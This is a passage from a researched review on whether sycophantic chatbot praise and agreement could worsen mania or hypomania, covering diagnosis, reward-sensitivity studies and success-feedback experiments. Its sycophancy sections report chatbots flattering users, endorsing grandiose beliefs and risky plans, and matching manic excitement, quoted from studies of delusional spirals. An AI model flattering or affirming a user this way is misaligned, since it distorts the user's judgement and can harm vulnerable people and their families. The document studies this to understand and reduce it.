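# Affirming AI Feedback and Manic or Hypomanic States

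## What are mania and hypomania, and what is affirming AI feedback?

Mania is a period of abnormally elevated or irritable mood and high energy that lasts a week or more and seriously disrupts a person's life. Hypomania is a milder and often shorter form of mania. Both are features of bipolar disorder, a recurrent mental illness that usually causes depression as well. Affirming AI feedback is any chatbot reply that praises the user, endorses what the user believes or plans, or matches the user's excitement. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on large language models, which are programs trained on very large collections of text to produce new text.

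Suppose a user has slept about three hours a night for three nights and does not feel tired. At 3 a.m., the user tells a chatbot about a scheme to end water shortages worldwide. The user intends to resign on Monday and put the family's savings into the scheme. The chatbot replies that the idea is brilliant, that few people could have seen it, and that now is the time to act. Whether such a reply can do harm depends on the user's state and on what the reply affirms.

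### Symptoms, duration and diagnosis

Many psychiatrists diagnose mania with the DSM-5-TR, the manual of the American Psychiatric Association. Its criteria, which *Reconceptualizing bipolar disorder through an integrative biological lens* sets out, require at least a week of elevated, expansive or irritable mood together with increased activity or energy. The week is waived if the person needs hospital care. At least three of seven further symptoms must be present, or four if the mood is only irritable:

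- inflated self-esteem or grandiosity
- a reduced need for sleep
- unusual talkativeness
- racing thoughts
- distractibility
- a surge in goal-directed activity, or restlessness
- risky pursuits such as spending sprees or foolish investments

A reduced need for sleep differs from insomnia. People with insomnia want to sleep and feel worse for missing it, whereas a manic person may feel rested after three hours of sleep.

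Hypomania has the same symptoms as mania, but according to *The Double-Edged Sword of Goal Engagement* (Johnson, Fulford and Carver, 2012), the symptoms need to last only four days and don't have to interfere with functioning. If the person has delusions or needs hospital care, psychiatrists classify the episode as mania.

The bipolar spectrum contains three main disorders. A single manic episode is enough for a diagnosis of bipolar I disorder, even if the person never becomes depressed. A person with bipolar II disorder has had both hypomania and major depression, each at least once, but has never been manic. In cyclothymic disorder, hypomanic and depressive symptoms come and go for at least two years (one year in young people) without amounting to a full episode. Researchers also study people who have no diagnosis but score high on questionnaires such as the Hypomanic Personality Scale,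 because high scores predict later bipolar diagnoses. The term "mania-prone" covers these people as well as those with a diagnosis.

Estimates of how common the bipolar spectrum is vary with the definition and the period measured. The World Health Organization's fact sheet *Bipolar disorder* (2025) reports that 37 million people, or 0.5% of the world's population, were living with the disorder in 2021. Lifetime estimates are higher. *Illuminating Hypomania in Early Adolescence* gives 0.6–1% for bipolar I and 0.4–1.1% for bipolar II, and Johnson and colleagues put the full spectrum at up to 4.5%. According to *Revisiting the prevalence of bipolar disorder*, surveys that also count people just below the diagnostic thresholds find even higher rates.

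The average age of onset is between 18 and 22, though many people have their first symptoms earlier. According to WHO, many people with the disorder go untreated or are misdiagnosed. A chatbot user in a first episode therefore has no diagnosis to mention.

An episode can quickly do lasting damage. Overspending, heavy drinking and risky sex are typical of mania, and some people harm themselves or others. Johnson and Weinberg (2022), in *Social and environmental variables as predictors of mania*, link bipolar spectrum disorders to unemployment, homelessness, legal trouble and a lower chance of getting and staying married. People with bipolar disorder have a raised risk of suicide and die on average 13 years earlier than the general population. These findings cover the whole illness, including depression, so they overstate the harm from mania alone. Outcomes also vary widely, and as many as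 a quarter of people with the disorder rate their own functioning as good or excellent.

### Why insight fades

Insight is a person's ability to recognise that they are ill. It tends to weaken as mood rises, partly because mania can feel very good. A WHO leaflet for the public (2019) describes the elevated mood as "feeling on top of the world". The pain of depression gives people a reason to seek help, but someone who wakes early, full of energy and with ideas arriving faster than they can write them down, has no comparable reason. They may conclude that they have finally recovered, particularly if they had been depressed in the months before.

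The illness also affects the judgement a person needs to notice it. Their inflated confidence extends to their assessment of themselves. Johnson and Weinberg note that manic people may be less sensitive to negative information, in which case a friend's warning or a bad bank statement would affect them less than it would have a month earlier. This account of fading insight is partly inferred from the symptoms, but it fits a common pattern in which other people notice the change first. *Bipolar disorder*, from the US National Institute of Mental Health, describes the shifts in behaviour and energy during an episode as noticeable to others. At 3 a.m. other people are usually asleep, and the chatbot has only the user's own account to go on.

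Hypomania is harder still to recognise. The person may be working well, and colleagues may admire the output. Nothing has gone wrong yet.

### Grandiosity, delusions and "AI psychosis"

Grandiosity is an inflated view of one's powers, importance or mission. It becomes a delusion when the belief is false and fixed, meaning that the person keeps it despite contrary evidence. WHO lists the two separately among manic symptoms, with a "highly inflated sense of self-worth" in one entry and fixed, mistaken grandiose beliefs in another. The user with the water scheme is grandiose if they overrate the idea but would drop it if an engineer found a flaw. If they decided that the engineer was working for a rival government, and nothing could persuade them otherwise, a psychiatrist would suspect a delusion. Many cases fall between the two, and a person can move from one to the other within days.

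Mania and psychosis are also separate, though they can occur together. Keith Sakata, a psychiatrist at the University of California San Francisco, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that psychiatrists diagnosing psychosis look for delusions, disorganised thinking or hallucinations. Drug use, trauma, fever, loss of sleep and schizophrenia can all bring on psychosis. A manic episode requires none of those three signs. A person who barely sleeps, talks without pause and spends the family savings can meet the criteria for mania without having any delusions, and a person with schizophrenia can have delusions without being manic.

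Press reports of "AI psychosis" often blur this distinction. In *Characterizing the spiral*, Augustin, Pollak and Morrin (2026) use the narrower term "AI-associated delusions" for persistent false beliefs that a user and a chatbot build up together over sustained interaction. They distinguish these from chatbot-linked mood disturbances. They also warn that most reported cases include no structured psychiatric assessment, so it is often unclear whether the person had a new psychosis, a flare-up of an older illness or beliefs that fell short of a delusion. In *You're Not Crazy*, Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues (2025) describe one of the better-documented cases, a 26-year-old woman they treated who had delusions and no history of psychosis or mania.

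The best-known figure for the scale of the problem also combines psychosis and mania, so it gives no estimate for mania alone. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, reported in October 2025 that 0.07% of users active in a given week showed possible signs of emergencies "related to psychosis or mania". Augustin and colleagues calculate that this is about half a million people.

*A simple model of AI psychosis*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, proposes that most of what people call AI psychosis is hypomania, with full mania much rarer and manic psychosis rarer still. Its author offers this as a model and does not try to prove it. The post quotes the Danish psychiatrist Søren Østergaard, who raised the possibility of chatbot-fuelled delusions in 2023. Østergaard suspects that if chatbots induce mania, they do so mainly by means other than reinforcing false beliefs, such as lifting mood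 and self-esteem or keeping people awake. If so, a chatbot could contribute to an episode without agreeing to anything untrue.

### Sycophancy and where it comes from

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user in ways that compromise accuracy or the user's interests. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) point out that a model should agree with correct claims and respect genuine preferences, and they count agreement as sycophantic only when the situation called for correction or resistance.

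Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Praise*, apply the same idea to praise. They score a reply by the amount of praise it contains minus the amount the situation warrants, and set negative results to zero. The warranted amount rises with how far the user's contribution exceeds what one would expect of that user. For example, warm praise for simple arithmetic suits a five-year-old but is excessive for an engineer.

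The usual explanation for sycophancy is training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers ask people which of two replies from a model they prefer, fit a second program, the reward model, to predict these choices, and then adjust the chatbot towards replies that the reward model scores highly. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out what happens if the raters lean towards agreement. In the idealised case, training multiplies the original probability of each reply by e^(βr), where r is the reply's reward and β is the strength of the training pressure, and then rescales the results to add up to one. Suppose that agreeing with a mistaken user and correcting them start out equally likely, and that agreement earns one extra unit of reward. The share of agreeing replies then rises from 50% to 73% with β = 1 and to 88% with β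 = 2, so a mild lean among raters can become a strong tendency in the model. Shapira and colleagues then took factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's own, and used public reward models to score 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each. Agreement scored higher on average on roughly 30–40% of the questions. Where correction scored higher, stronger selection for reward made the model less sycophantic.

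Human raters may be less to blame than this account suggests. Bhattacharjee and colleagues at Meta examined three large collections of human preferences and found that the preferred reply was usually no more agreeable than the alternative. Across all comparisons, including ties, raters chose the more agreeable reply only 1.5 to 10.6 percentage points more often than the less agreeable one, depending on the collection. This preference was often largest when the user was right. In one collection, raters tended to prefer the less agreeable reply when users made unsupported claims about themselves, which are probably the closest thing in these data to grandiose statements.

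The Meta researchers traced sycophancy to two other sources. The first is the use of AI models to grade replies, which some developers do. When the researchers asked a model to write grading rules for "supportiveness", the rules penalised replies that challenged the user's position. A small model trained on such rules agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often than one trained on opposite rules. The second source is stored information about the user. Placing a one-paragraph profile just before the message raised inappropriate agreement in all 14 models tested, by about 7 points on average. The profiles were synthetic, so the size of the effect for real users is unknown.

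### Four kinds of affirmation

Augustin and colleagues observe that writers on AI-associated delusions use "sycophancy" to mean several things, including validating a belief, elaborating it and mirroring the user's emotion. For mania, it helps to separate four things an affirming reply can do. The example replies below are invented answers to the user with the water scheme.

| What the reply does | Example | When it is unwarranted |
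|---|---|---|
| Praises the person | "You have a rare mind." | The user has shown nothing to support it |
| Endorses a belief | "Yes, this would end water shortages." | The claim is false or untested |
| Endorses a plan | "Resign on Monday and put the savings in." | The likely losses are too great for the chance of success |
| Matches a mood | "This is thrilling! Tell me everything!" | The excitement is itself a warning sign |

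A model can flatter users while disagreeing with them, or agree without praising them. Vennemeyer and colleagues make this point in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025), which treats praise and agreement as separate behaviours inside language models. Praise also differs from comfort because it judges the person. "That is a brilliant insight" is praise, while "I understand why you feel that way" only acknowledges a feeling.

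Beliefs and plans need to be considered separately because either can be dangerous. The water scheme might rest on sound chemistry and still be a terrible reason to resign on Monday, which a chatbot that checks only the facts would miss. A user may also hold a wildly false belief without intending to act on it.

Matching a mood is the least studied of the four. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026) had 877 people read conversations with chatbots and rate the chatbot's behaviour. The ratings fell into three related groups: uncritical agreement, obsequiousness and excitement. Readers who saw more obsequiousness thought worse of the chatbot, but those who saw more excitement tended to think better of it. People may therefore like an enthusiastic reply even when open flattery would put them off. However, the scale measures how excited the chatbot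 seems, not whether its excitement rises and falls with the user's mood. It is also hard to judge whether mood matching is warranted, since a mood is neither true nor false.

Real replies often do several of these things at once. *Position* (2026), a paper calling for language models that serve users' well-being, describes how emotional support can turn into endorsement. A frightened user seeks reassurance, the chatbot affirms the user's interpretation along with the feeling, and the user takes this as confirmation. Excited users get a different mixture. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Mehta and colleagues (2026) found that chatbots rephrased and extended what a user had said, then told the user that they were unique and that their ideas had grand implications. One chatbot described a user's thought as "exactly the kind of thing that becomes multibillion-dollar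 IP". That reply endorses a belief about the idea's value, flatters the user, and comes close to recommending a business plan.

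## Do successes bring on mania in people prone to it?

People with bipolar disorder tend to have more manic symptoms in the months after they reach an important goal, such as finishing a degree or getting married. The evidence comes from a few small prospective studies, in which researchers followed people over time and recorded both events and symptoms. Most measured changes in symptom scores, and none tested whether a success leads to a new episode of full mania.

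### The behavioural approach system

The usual explanation is that people prone to mania respond unusually strongly to reward. It relies on the behavioural approach system (BAS), a proposed brain system that drives people to pursue rewards. The psychologist Jeffrey Gray developed the concept, and Richard Depue and colleagues applied it to bipolar disorder in the late 1980s. *The Role of the Behavioral Approach System (BAS) in Bipolar Spectrum Disorders* (Alloy and Abramson, 2010) describes a later version of the theory.

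The system responds to signs that a reward is close or has arrived. These signs can be external, such as a job offer, or internal, such as a growing expectation of success. The response includes energy, optimism, euphoria, a drive to do more and a reduced need for sleep, which closely resemble the symptoms of mania. Its strength depends on the person's sensitivity, which is a stable trait in this theory. Suppose two students win the same scholarship. The less sensitive student celebrates and is back to normal by the weekend, while the more sensitive one has by then planned a doctorate, a company and a move abroad, and is hardly sleeping.

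Definite failures and losses shut the system down, which can lead to depression in a sensitive person. The theory can therefore explain both poles of bipolar disorder with one trait. It can also explain irritable mania, because an insult or obstacle can activate the system and produce anger instead of joy.

A simple equation expresses the role of sensitivity. Let M be a person's manic symptoms, S their sensitivity and E the number of rewarding events they have had. Then

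M = a + bS + cE + dSE

where a, b, c and d are numbers that researchers estimate from data. One more event raises symptoms by c + dS. If d is zero, an event affects everyone equally. The theory predicts that d is positive, so that sensitive people react more. A study may find that sensitive people have more symptoms (b), or that symptoms rise after successes (c). Either result fits the theory, but neither tests its central claim.

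The theory also includes a feedback loop. A person whose mood is rising takes on more projects, some of these succeed, and the successes activate the system further. The loop makes the theory more realistic but harder to test, because successes can be a result of rising mood as well as a cause of it.

### Does high sensitivity predict illness?

Most researchers measure BAS sensitivity with a questionnaire about drive, fun-seeking and response to reward. The other main methods are tasks that offer rewards and scalp recordings that compare electrical activity in the left and right frontal areas of the brain. Relatively greater activity on the left is associated with a more active BAS.

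Alloy and Abramson's group selected people with high or moderate questionnaire scores and compared their diagnoses. Half of the high scorers had ever met the criteria for a bipolar spectrum disorder, compared with 8.3% of the moderate scorers. Past episodes might have raised the scores, so the researchers also followed people who had never had the disorder. Of these, 15.4% of the high scorers developed it, compared with 4.4% of the moderate scorers. High scorers had about three and a half times the risk, but most did not develop the disorder during the follow-up.

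Alloy and Abramson report that among people who already have a bipolar spectrum disorder, higher reward sensitivity scores predict more manic symptoms, a faster return of hypomania or mania, and progression from cyclothymia or bipolar II to a more severe diagnosis. *Risk for bipolar spectrum disorders associated with positive urgency* (2022) cites preliminary evidence that people with greater reward sensitivity are more likely to act rashly when they feel good. That combination may matter more than sensitivity alone. Among students with bipolar spectrum disorders, those with high sensitivity and low impulsivity got better grades than the rest.

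Not every result fits this pattern. Gerstein (2011), in *The Long-Term Course of Bipolar Spectrum Disorder*, found no relationship between sensitivity and age at first episode. In *Dysfunctional Cognition in Individuals With an Increased Risk for Mania* (2021), people at higher risk for mania did not score higher on a scale of attitudes to goal attainment, though they did on a scale with items such as "I have new goals". The attitude items may have been too general to detect a difference.

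Researchers also disagree about whether sensitivity to reward is stable. Alloy and Abramson say that questionnaire scores stay steady as mood changes. Zou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Dynamics of Reward Dysfunction in Psychiatric Disorders*, argue that the response to reward rises and falls with mood, and may be excessive during mania or hypomania and normal or even blunted at other times. They add that results vary with the sample, the measure and the medication people take. If they are right, the same good news could have little effect on a person at one time and a large effect when their mood is already slightly elevated.

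### Separating causes from consequences

A person who is becoming manic may launch a business, propose marriage or win over an investor. If a researcher records a success followed by mania, the success looks like a trigger even though the illness produced it. *A Retrospective Study of the Influence of Life Events and Social Support* (2025) raises the possibility that mania comes before positive events.

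Questionnaires are poorly suited to this problem because a tick beside "started a new job" doesn't show how the job came about. Johnson and Weinberg therefore limited their discussion of recent events to studies that used interviews, such as the Bedford College Life Events and Difficulties Schedule. The interviewer asks about the circumstances of each event, and raters discard events that symptoms may have caused. They would normally keep a graduation after four years of study but not a company founded during three sleepless nights. Researchers also adjust for the symptoms people had at the start, so that someone who already had manic symptoms does not count as a new case.

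This method reduces the problem but does not remove it. Early changes in energy and confidence can be too slight to show on a rating scale, yet still help someone get a promotion. Independence is also easier to establish for a relative's death than for an achievement, which nearly always depends on the person's own effort. But an event caused by the illness can still make it worse, and a study that excludes such events will miss that effect.

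Gerstein examined whether hypomania leads to successes by counting goal-related and other activating events in the month after an episode began. People averaged 0.55 such events after a hypomanic episode began and 0.30 after a major depression began, which suggests that hypomania does lead to successes. However, the average after a minor depression began was 0.68, so the pattern is not consistent.

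### What happens after people reach a goal

Five prospective studies provide most of the evidence on goals. Sheri Johnson, first author on the 2022 review, led two of them, in 2000 and 2008. Nusslock and colleagues followed students through an exam period in 2007. Francis-Raniere, Alloy and Abramson (*Depressive personality styles and bipolar spectrum disorders*, 2006) and Gerstein examined whether the way a person thinks about achievement makes a difference.

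| Study | Participants | Follow-up | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Johnson's 2000 study | 43 adults with bipolar I | 2 years | Manic symptoms rose in the two months after people reached a goal |
| Johnson's 2008 study | 125 adults with bipolar I | 27 months on average | Manic symptoms again rose after people reached a goal |
| Nusslock and colleagues | 68 students with bipolar II or cyclothymia | 6 weeks | Far more students had hypomania if they were preparing for exams |
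| Francis-Raniere and colleagues | 106 people with bipolar II or milder disorders | 4 months | Hypomanic symptoms rose after positive events in self-critical, performance-focused people |
| Gerstein | 112 students with bipolar spectrum disorders and 105 without | About 3 years | Positive events went with more hypomanic episodes mainly in perfectionistic people |

Johnson's two studies are the most direct evidence that attaining a goal can bring on manic symptoms. The researchers counted events such as marrying, having a child or completing a degree, excluded those that symptoms might have caused, and rated symptoms every month. Manic symptoms rose after these events but depressive symptoms did not, which makes it less likely that the rise was a response to major events in general. Johnson and Weinberg's review doesn't report how much manic symptoms rose, so the typical rise could have been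 a few restless days or something a doctor would treat.

In the exam study, according to Alloy and Abramson, 42% of the students who were studying for final exams developed a hypomanic episode during exam week, compared with 4% of those who had no exams. The university sets the exam timetable, so hypomania can't have caused the exams. But the 68 students were divided between two groups, so the 4% represents only one or two people, and the true difference could be much smaller than tenfold. Students without exams may also have differed in other ways, for example because they had dropped courses, which students with bipolar disorders do more often than others. Exams also mean late nights, and sleep loss can raise manic symptoms by itself. The students taking exams were also still striving for a goal they had not yet reached, so the study supports the broader claim that pursuing rewards can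 activate symptoms, but is weaker evidence that success does.

Francis-Raniere and colleagues tested whether events affect people more when they match what those people care about. They measured personality style at the start, then interviewed people four months later about their symptoms and recent events. In people who were self-critical and judged themselves by their performance, positive events that matched this style predicted more hypomanic symptoms, and negative events that matched it predicted more depressive ones. Such a person may take a good exam result as evidence of their worth.

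Gerstein's dissertation tested the central claim of the BAS theory, that events have more effect on people with higher sensitivity. If the claim is right, d in the equation above should be greater than zero. Gerstein found that d did not differ significantly from zero for hypomanic episodes. However, only 35 people with a bipolar spectrum disorder and 53 without one completed the sensitivity questionnaire. Gerstein calculated that a sample of this size had a 37% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect, while researchers usually want at least 80%. The result is therefore weak evidence against the theory.

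A second result from the dissertation is harder to dismiss. In a larger sample of 200 people, the number of positive goal-related events had almost no relationship with the number of hypomanic episodes after Gerstein controlled for time in the study, treatment, other disorders and perfectionism. One reason may be that many of the events were smaller than Johnson's examples of weddings, births and degrees. Students with bipolar spectrum disorders reported an average of 88 activating events each, so many of them must have been minor. If that explains the difference, small everyday successes do little on their own to bring on hypomania.

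Perfectionistic people were the exception. Among those who scored above the midpoint on a measure of performance perfectionism, there was about one more hypomanic episode for every 20 extra achievements, compared with one for every 100 among those below the midpoint. Adding this difference to the statistical model explained 6 to 8 percentage points more of the variation in episodes, depending on which events Gerstein counted. However, the analysis combined students with and without bipolar disorders, and those with a disorder were more perfectionistic and far more likely to have hypomania. Bipolar disorder may therefore explain part of the difference between people high and low in perfectionism.

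Similarly, Gerstein found that pleasant social events were more strongly related to hypomanic episodes in people who cared a lot about others' approval than in people who cared less. The BAS theory doesn't predict this, since approval-seeking is irrelevant to the system in that theory. The result comes from one sample and has the same weakness as the perfectionism analysis, but it matters here because praise is a social reward as much as a sign of achievement.

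### From symptom scores to episodes

A rise in symptoms is much easier to detect than a new episode. The median time between manic episodes in bipolar I disorder is about a year, so researchers who follow 50 people for a few months will see few episodes. They can score every person's symptoms each month, which gives them far more data. For this reason, Johnson and Weinberg say, most studies had enough participants to examine changes in symptoms but too few to examine the onset or return of the disorder. When researchers studying goals did count episodes, they counted hypomanic ones. A large enough rise in symptoms would plausibly become full mania, but nobody has shown that this happens after successes.

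The five studies are also not fully independent. Johnson led two, and the other three came from Alloy and Abramson's research programme and may include some of the same students. Both groups worked within the BAS theory, and Johnson co-wrote the review that brings the results together. The agreement between the two groups is reassuring, particularly because they studied different populations, but no outside team has repeated the work yet.

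The most recent of the five studies dates from 2011, and no new prospective test of goal attainment seems to have appeared since the 2022 review. Zou and colleagues still treat goal-attainment events as evidence for a link between reward sensitivity and manic symptoms, but they add no new data on them.

Almost everything above concerns people who already had a bipolar spectrum disorder. Very little research examines whether a success can start a first episode in someone who is vulnerable but has never been ill, as would be true of many at-risk chatbot users. *Circadian, Reward, and Emotion Systems in Teens prospective longitudinal study*, a protocol published in 2023, describes a study that should help by testing whether reward sensitivity, together with life events and disrupted daily rhythms, predicts a first onset in teenagers.

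### Why a goal differs from a treat

In Johnson's 2000 study, reaching a goal predicted manic symptoms better than positive events in general did. Unlike a surprise gift or a sunny holiday, reaching a goal shows the person that their effort worked, which makes further effort seem worthwhile.

What people do after a success may explain much of its effect. Johnson and Weinberg describe a daily monitoring study in which people with bipolar disorder became more active and energetic than others after initial progress towards a goal. In another study, people with bipolar I disorder who set new goals and spent more time pursuing them had more manic symptoms over the following months. Together these results suggest that success leads to new goals, which lead to more activity, which increases symptoms. Johnson and Weinberg think this could account for at least part of the effect of attaining a goal,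 though no study has followed the whole sequence.

If the sequence is right, what a person does in the hours after a success matters as much as the success itself. A newly promoted manager who goes to dinner and then to bed would be at lower risk of mania than one who stays up drafting plans for three companies. A chatbot could add to the second manager's risk by helping to draft the plans.

*Positive beliefs about mania held by individuals with bipolar disorder*, a systematic review from June 2026, points out that goal-based theories leave out other things people value in mania, including higher self-esteem and the enjoyment of feeling high. These could draw someone towards mania even if they hadn't achieved anything. Laboratory experiments on praise and success feedback test that possibility more directly than life-event studies can.

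### Support, conflict and loss

The evidence suggests that supportive friends do not raise the risk of manic symptoms, so not all pleasant contact with other people seems to bring them on. Five studies in Johnson and Weinberg's review, with between 31 and 173 participants and follow-ups of a month to two years, found no relationship between social support and manic symptoms, relapse or admission to hospital for mania. Small studies can miss real effects, but researchers using similar measures did find that support predicted changes in depression. Similarly, general measures of family life predicted depression in most studies and mania in almost none.

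These findings make it unlikely that kindness itself is a trigger. They don't rule out praise, because the questionnaires asked whether people had others to rely on and were satisfied with their help. A dependable friend can still tell someone that a plan is foolish.

Studies have linked conflict with friends or family to later hypomania or manic symptoms, but findings on criticism are mixed. In a Zurich study, 38 people who had developed hypomania by age 30 had reported more conflict with friends at 22 than 377 people who had not. Among 58 adolescents with bipolar disorder, family conflict predicted longer-lasting manic symptoms over two years, and symptoms fell faster in families where conflict eased. A study of 360 patients found that distress over relatives' criticism predicted changes in manic symptoms, while the severity of the criticism did not. Among younger children with mania, a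 mother's criticism did not predict relapse, although a lack of maternal warmth did.

Johnson and Weinberg suggest that conflict and criticism matter because they agitate people. This fits the BAS theory, in which anger at an obstacle activates the same system as the prospect of a reward. So harsh contradiction is not necessarily a safe alternative to praise.

Other negative events mostly predict depression. When researchers counted only events the illness had not caused, misfortunes and long-running stress led to more depressive symptoms and slower recovery from depression, with no comparable effect on mania. In one eight-month study of 96 people, neither losses nor dangers predicted manic symptoms. Childhood abuse is a partial exception. Among 375 young people with bipolar spectrum disorders, those who had been abused had 1.4 times the risk of hypomanic episodes, but no significantly higher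 risk of full mania.

Some evidence links bipolar episodes to setbacks rather than successes. Psychiatric News reported a study in which people with bipolar disorder were two to three times more likely to have another episode if they had experienced losses, relationship problems or financial difficulties in the previous year. The figure covers all bipolar episodes, so depression could account for much of it. But people who had never had the disorder were also two to three times more likely to develop it after such stresses, and a diagnosis requires manic or hypomanic symptoms. Relationship and money problems are also typical early effects of a rising mood, which may explain part of the result.

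Mania can also follow a death in the family, which is the clearest challenge to the idea that only rewarding events matter. In *Mania Following Bereavement*, Carmassi, Shear and colleagues (2020) found 12 published cases of a first manic episode after the loss of someone close. Seven of these people had no earlier mood disorder. The researchers added a case of their own, a man in his seventies with a history of depression. In the weeks after his wife died, his mood and energy rose and he slept less. During the episode, which lasted about 18 months, he travelled around the world and made risky property investments. He had been prescribed an antidepressant and was managing his own medication, either of which might have contributed.

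Case reports can't show how often this happens, and in some of the published cases the symptoms began years after the death. Larger studies have had mixed results. A survey of 27,534 people in the United States linked the unexpected death of a loved one to a first manic episode, even in people with no earlier mood, anxiety or alcohol disorder. A Danish study of 1,565 first psychiatric admissions found that people admitted for mania were more likely than the general population to have lost a mother or sibling to suicide, but not to other causes. Suicide and bipolar disorder both run in families, so shared genes could explain the Danish result.

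The BAS theory does not easily explain manic symptoms that follow a bereavement, because a bereavement is a loss rather than a reward. Carmassi and colleagues discuss several explanations, including an older psychoanalytic idea that mania is a way to escape painful feelings. They also point out that grief disrupts sleep and daily routine, which could bring on manic symptoms without any success or praise.

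## What does praise do to people prone to mania?

Researchers have hardly tested whether praise itself triggers mania. The closest evidence comes from experiments in which psychologists tell people, often falsely, that they did well at a task, and then compare how mania-prone people and others react. After this feedback, mania-prone people tend to become more confident than others and to choose harder tasks. In most of the experiments, they feel no happier than others at first, although their good mood may last longer.

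In the life-event studies, a rising mood could have produced the success. False feedback avoids this problem because the experimenter decides who is told they succeeded. If two groups hear the same good news and react differently, their achievements can't explain the difference. False feedback is also closer to unwarranted praise than a real degree or wedding is, because the person hasn't earned it.

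### Happiness after good news

In a small 2006 experiment, described in a review by Johnson and colleagues, Farmer and colleagues recruited 15 people with bipolar disorder who were well at the time and 19 people without it. Participants had to respond quickly to some signals and hold back for others. After a two-minute practice, the experimenters told them that they had been very fast. Participants rated their mood once before hearing this and three times afterwards. Mood improved by a similar amount in both groups. By the last rating, the comparison group's mood had returned to its starting level, while the people with bipolar disorder were still happier than before.

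All four ratings came during a single task, so the delay could be only minutes. With only 34 participants, the experiment could also have missed a modest difference in the first lift. However, other studies found no such difference either. Johnson and colleagues cite work in which people with bipolar disorder reacted no more strongly than others to gambling wins or happy film clips. In the 2025 study *Neural signatures of risk-taking adaptions across health, bipolar disorder, and lithium treatment*, people did a task at home that involved wins and losses, and rated their happiness before and after each session. Winning raised happiness by about the same amount in people with few bipolar features and in people with a diagnosis.

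There are exceptions, including at least one experiment in which false success feedback lifted mood more among people at risk. *Risk for mania and positive emotional responding* reports that among 90 people who watched film clips, those at high risk for mania felt more positive emotion than those at low risk, whether the clips were positive, negative or neutral. This suggests that they felt better in general and did not react more strongly to pleasant things. Brain scans don't settle the matter because, according to *The dopamine hypothesis of bipolar affective disorder*, scans of medicated people with bipolar I disorder between episodes have shown stronger, weaker and normal responses to reward feedback.

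Johnson and colleagues point to evidence that people with bipolar disorder tend to dwell on their own good qualities when they feel good, which might make the mood last longer. A compliment would give them more to dwell on. However, slow recovery may not be specific to good news. In a 28-day diary study by Wright, Lam and Brown, people with bipolar disorder also took more days than others to recover from frustrated goals, though their first reaction was no stronger.

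A mood that lingers can affect later judgements. *Mood as Representation of Momentum* describes an experiment in which people played two sets of slot machines with similar odds and, in between, spun a wheel that won or lost them $7. Among people who described their emotions as unstable, winners later preferred the machines they had played after the spin, and losers preferred the earlier ones. Emotional instability is not the same as being prone to mania, but the experiment shows how a brief lift in mood could make unrelated things that follow seem more rewarding.

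### Confidence after a success

The differences in confidence are clearer than those in happiness. In 1979 Stern and Berrenberg gave students false success feedback and then asked how likely they were to guess a coin toss correctly. Nobody can expect to do better than 50%, so any higher estimate is overconfident. Only the students with a history of mild manic symptoms were overconfident, and this difference appeared only after the success feedback.

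In 2010, T. D. Meyer and colleagues told students that they had succeeded at throwing dice, which is pure chance, and asked them why. Students at risk for bipolar disorder were more likely than others to give an internal and global explanation, one that credits something about themselves that would also help them elsewhere. An example is "I have a gift for this," as opposed to "the dice fell well."

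This result matters for praise because many compliments are internal and global explanations. If a chatbot tells a user "you have a rare mind", the user no longer has to infer a general talent from one good idea. The dice experiment did not test whether mania-prone people accept such an explanation as readily as they invent one.

Extreme explanations of events may also predict mania or hypomania. Stange, Sylvia and colleagues (2013), in *Extreme attributions predict transition from depression to mania or hypomania*, followed 105 people with bipolar disorder for up to a year, starting when they were depressed. Those who gave extreme explanations for good and bad events were more likely to switch into mania or hypomania, and switched sooner. The result held after the researchers adjusted for symptoms at the start. But only 22 people switched, five of them to full mania. Extremely pessimistic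 explanations predicted a switch just as well as extremely optimistic ones, so all-or-nothing thinking could explain the result as well as an inflated view of oneself.

In a 2008 questionnaire, Eisner, Johnson and Carver asked people how they would feel after various small successes. Mania-prone people reported bigger leaps in confidence. One item, quoted in Johnson and Fulford's *Preventing Mania* (2009), describes someone whose small financial success makes them believe they could become a millionaire. Because the successes were hypothetical, the questionnaire shows how people expect to react, and it is weaker evidence than the coin toss, where the students had just received the feedback.

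The evidence is less clear on how confident mania-prone people are before a success. Johnson and Fulford describe these people's judgements as fairly normal until the first success, but also cite studies in which people vulnerable to bipolar disorder were more confident than others even when well. Success may therefore add to confidence that is already somewhat high. Mansell and Lam found in 2006 that people with bipolar I disorder were more inclined than others to ignore advice when they were in a good mood, so a warning given after repeated praise may have less effect than the same warning given before it.

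### Inflated self-views and relapse

A person's settled view of themselves also seems to matter. In *Sense of hyper-positive self and response to cognitive therapy in bipolar disorder*, Lam, Wright and Sham (2005) used a scale to measure how much 103 people with bipolar I disorder valued, and saw in themselves, the qualities of being "mildly high", such as dynamism, persuasiveness and productiveness. They then randomly assigned the participants to cognitive therapy or a control group. High scorers were more likely to relapse, even after the researchers adjusted for mood, social functioning and the number of past episodes.

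This finding does not show that high confidence leads to mania, although Johnson and Fulford cite it as evidence that it does. A relapse in bipolar disorder can be depressive. The link between self-view and relapse also depended on whether people had received therapy, which worked less well for high scorers. So the scale may partly identify people who want to keep a mildly elevated mood, and who benefit less from a treatment that teaches them to control their mood.

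People who have never been ill can hold similar views. *Dysfunctional Cognition in Individuals With an Increased Risk for Mania*, an Austrian survey of 255 students, found that those at higher risk agreed more with statements such as "I am the best", even after the researchers adjusted for current symptoms. The researchers caution that the risk and belief questionnaires overlap, which may explain part of this relationship.

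Praise for being dynamic or brilliant would confirm what people prone to mania already believe about themselves. But Lam and colleagues found that scores on their scale of these beliefs were fairly stable over six months, so a few compliments may do little to change the beliefs. The finding is better evidence of who is vulnerable than of how praise affects them.

### Wins that count for more than losses

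If mania-prone people gave more weight to good results than to bad ones, that would help explain their overconfidence. Mason, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2012), in *Better Than I Thought*, looked for this positive evaluation bias in the brain. They screened 652 students in Manchester with the Hypomanic Personality Scale and analysed results from 45 of them, 15 each with low, medium and high scores. None reported a history of psychiatric illness.

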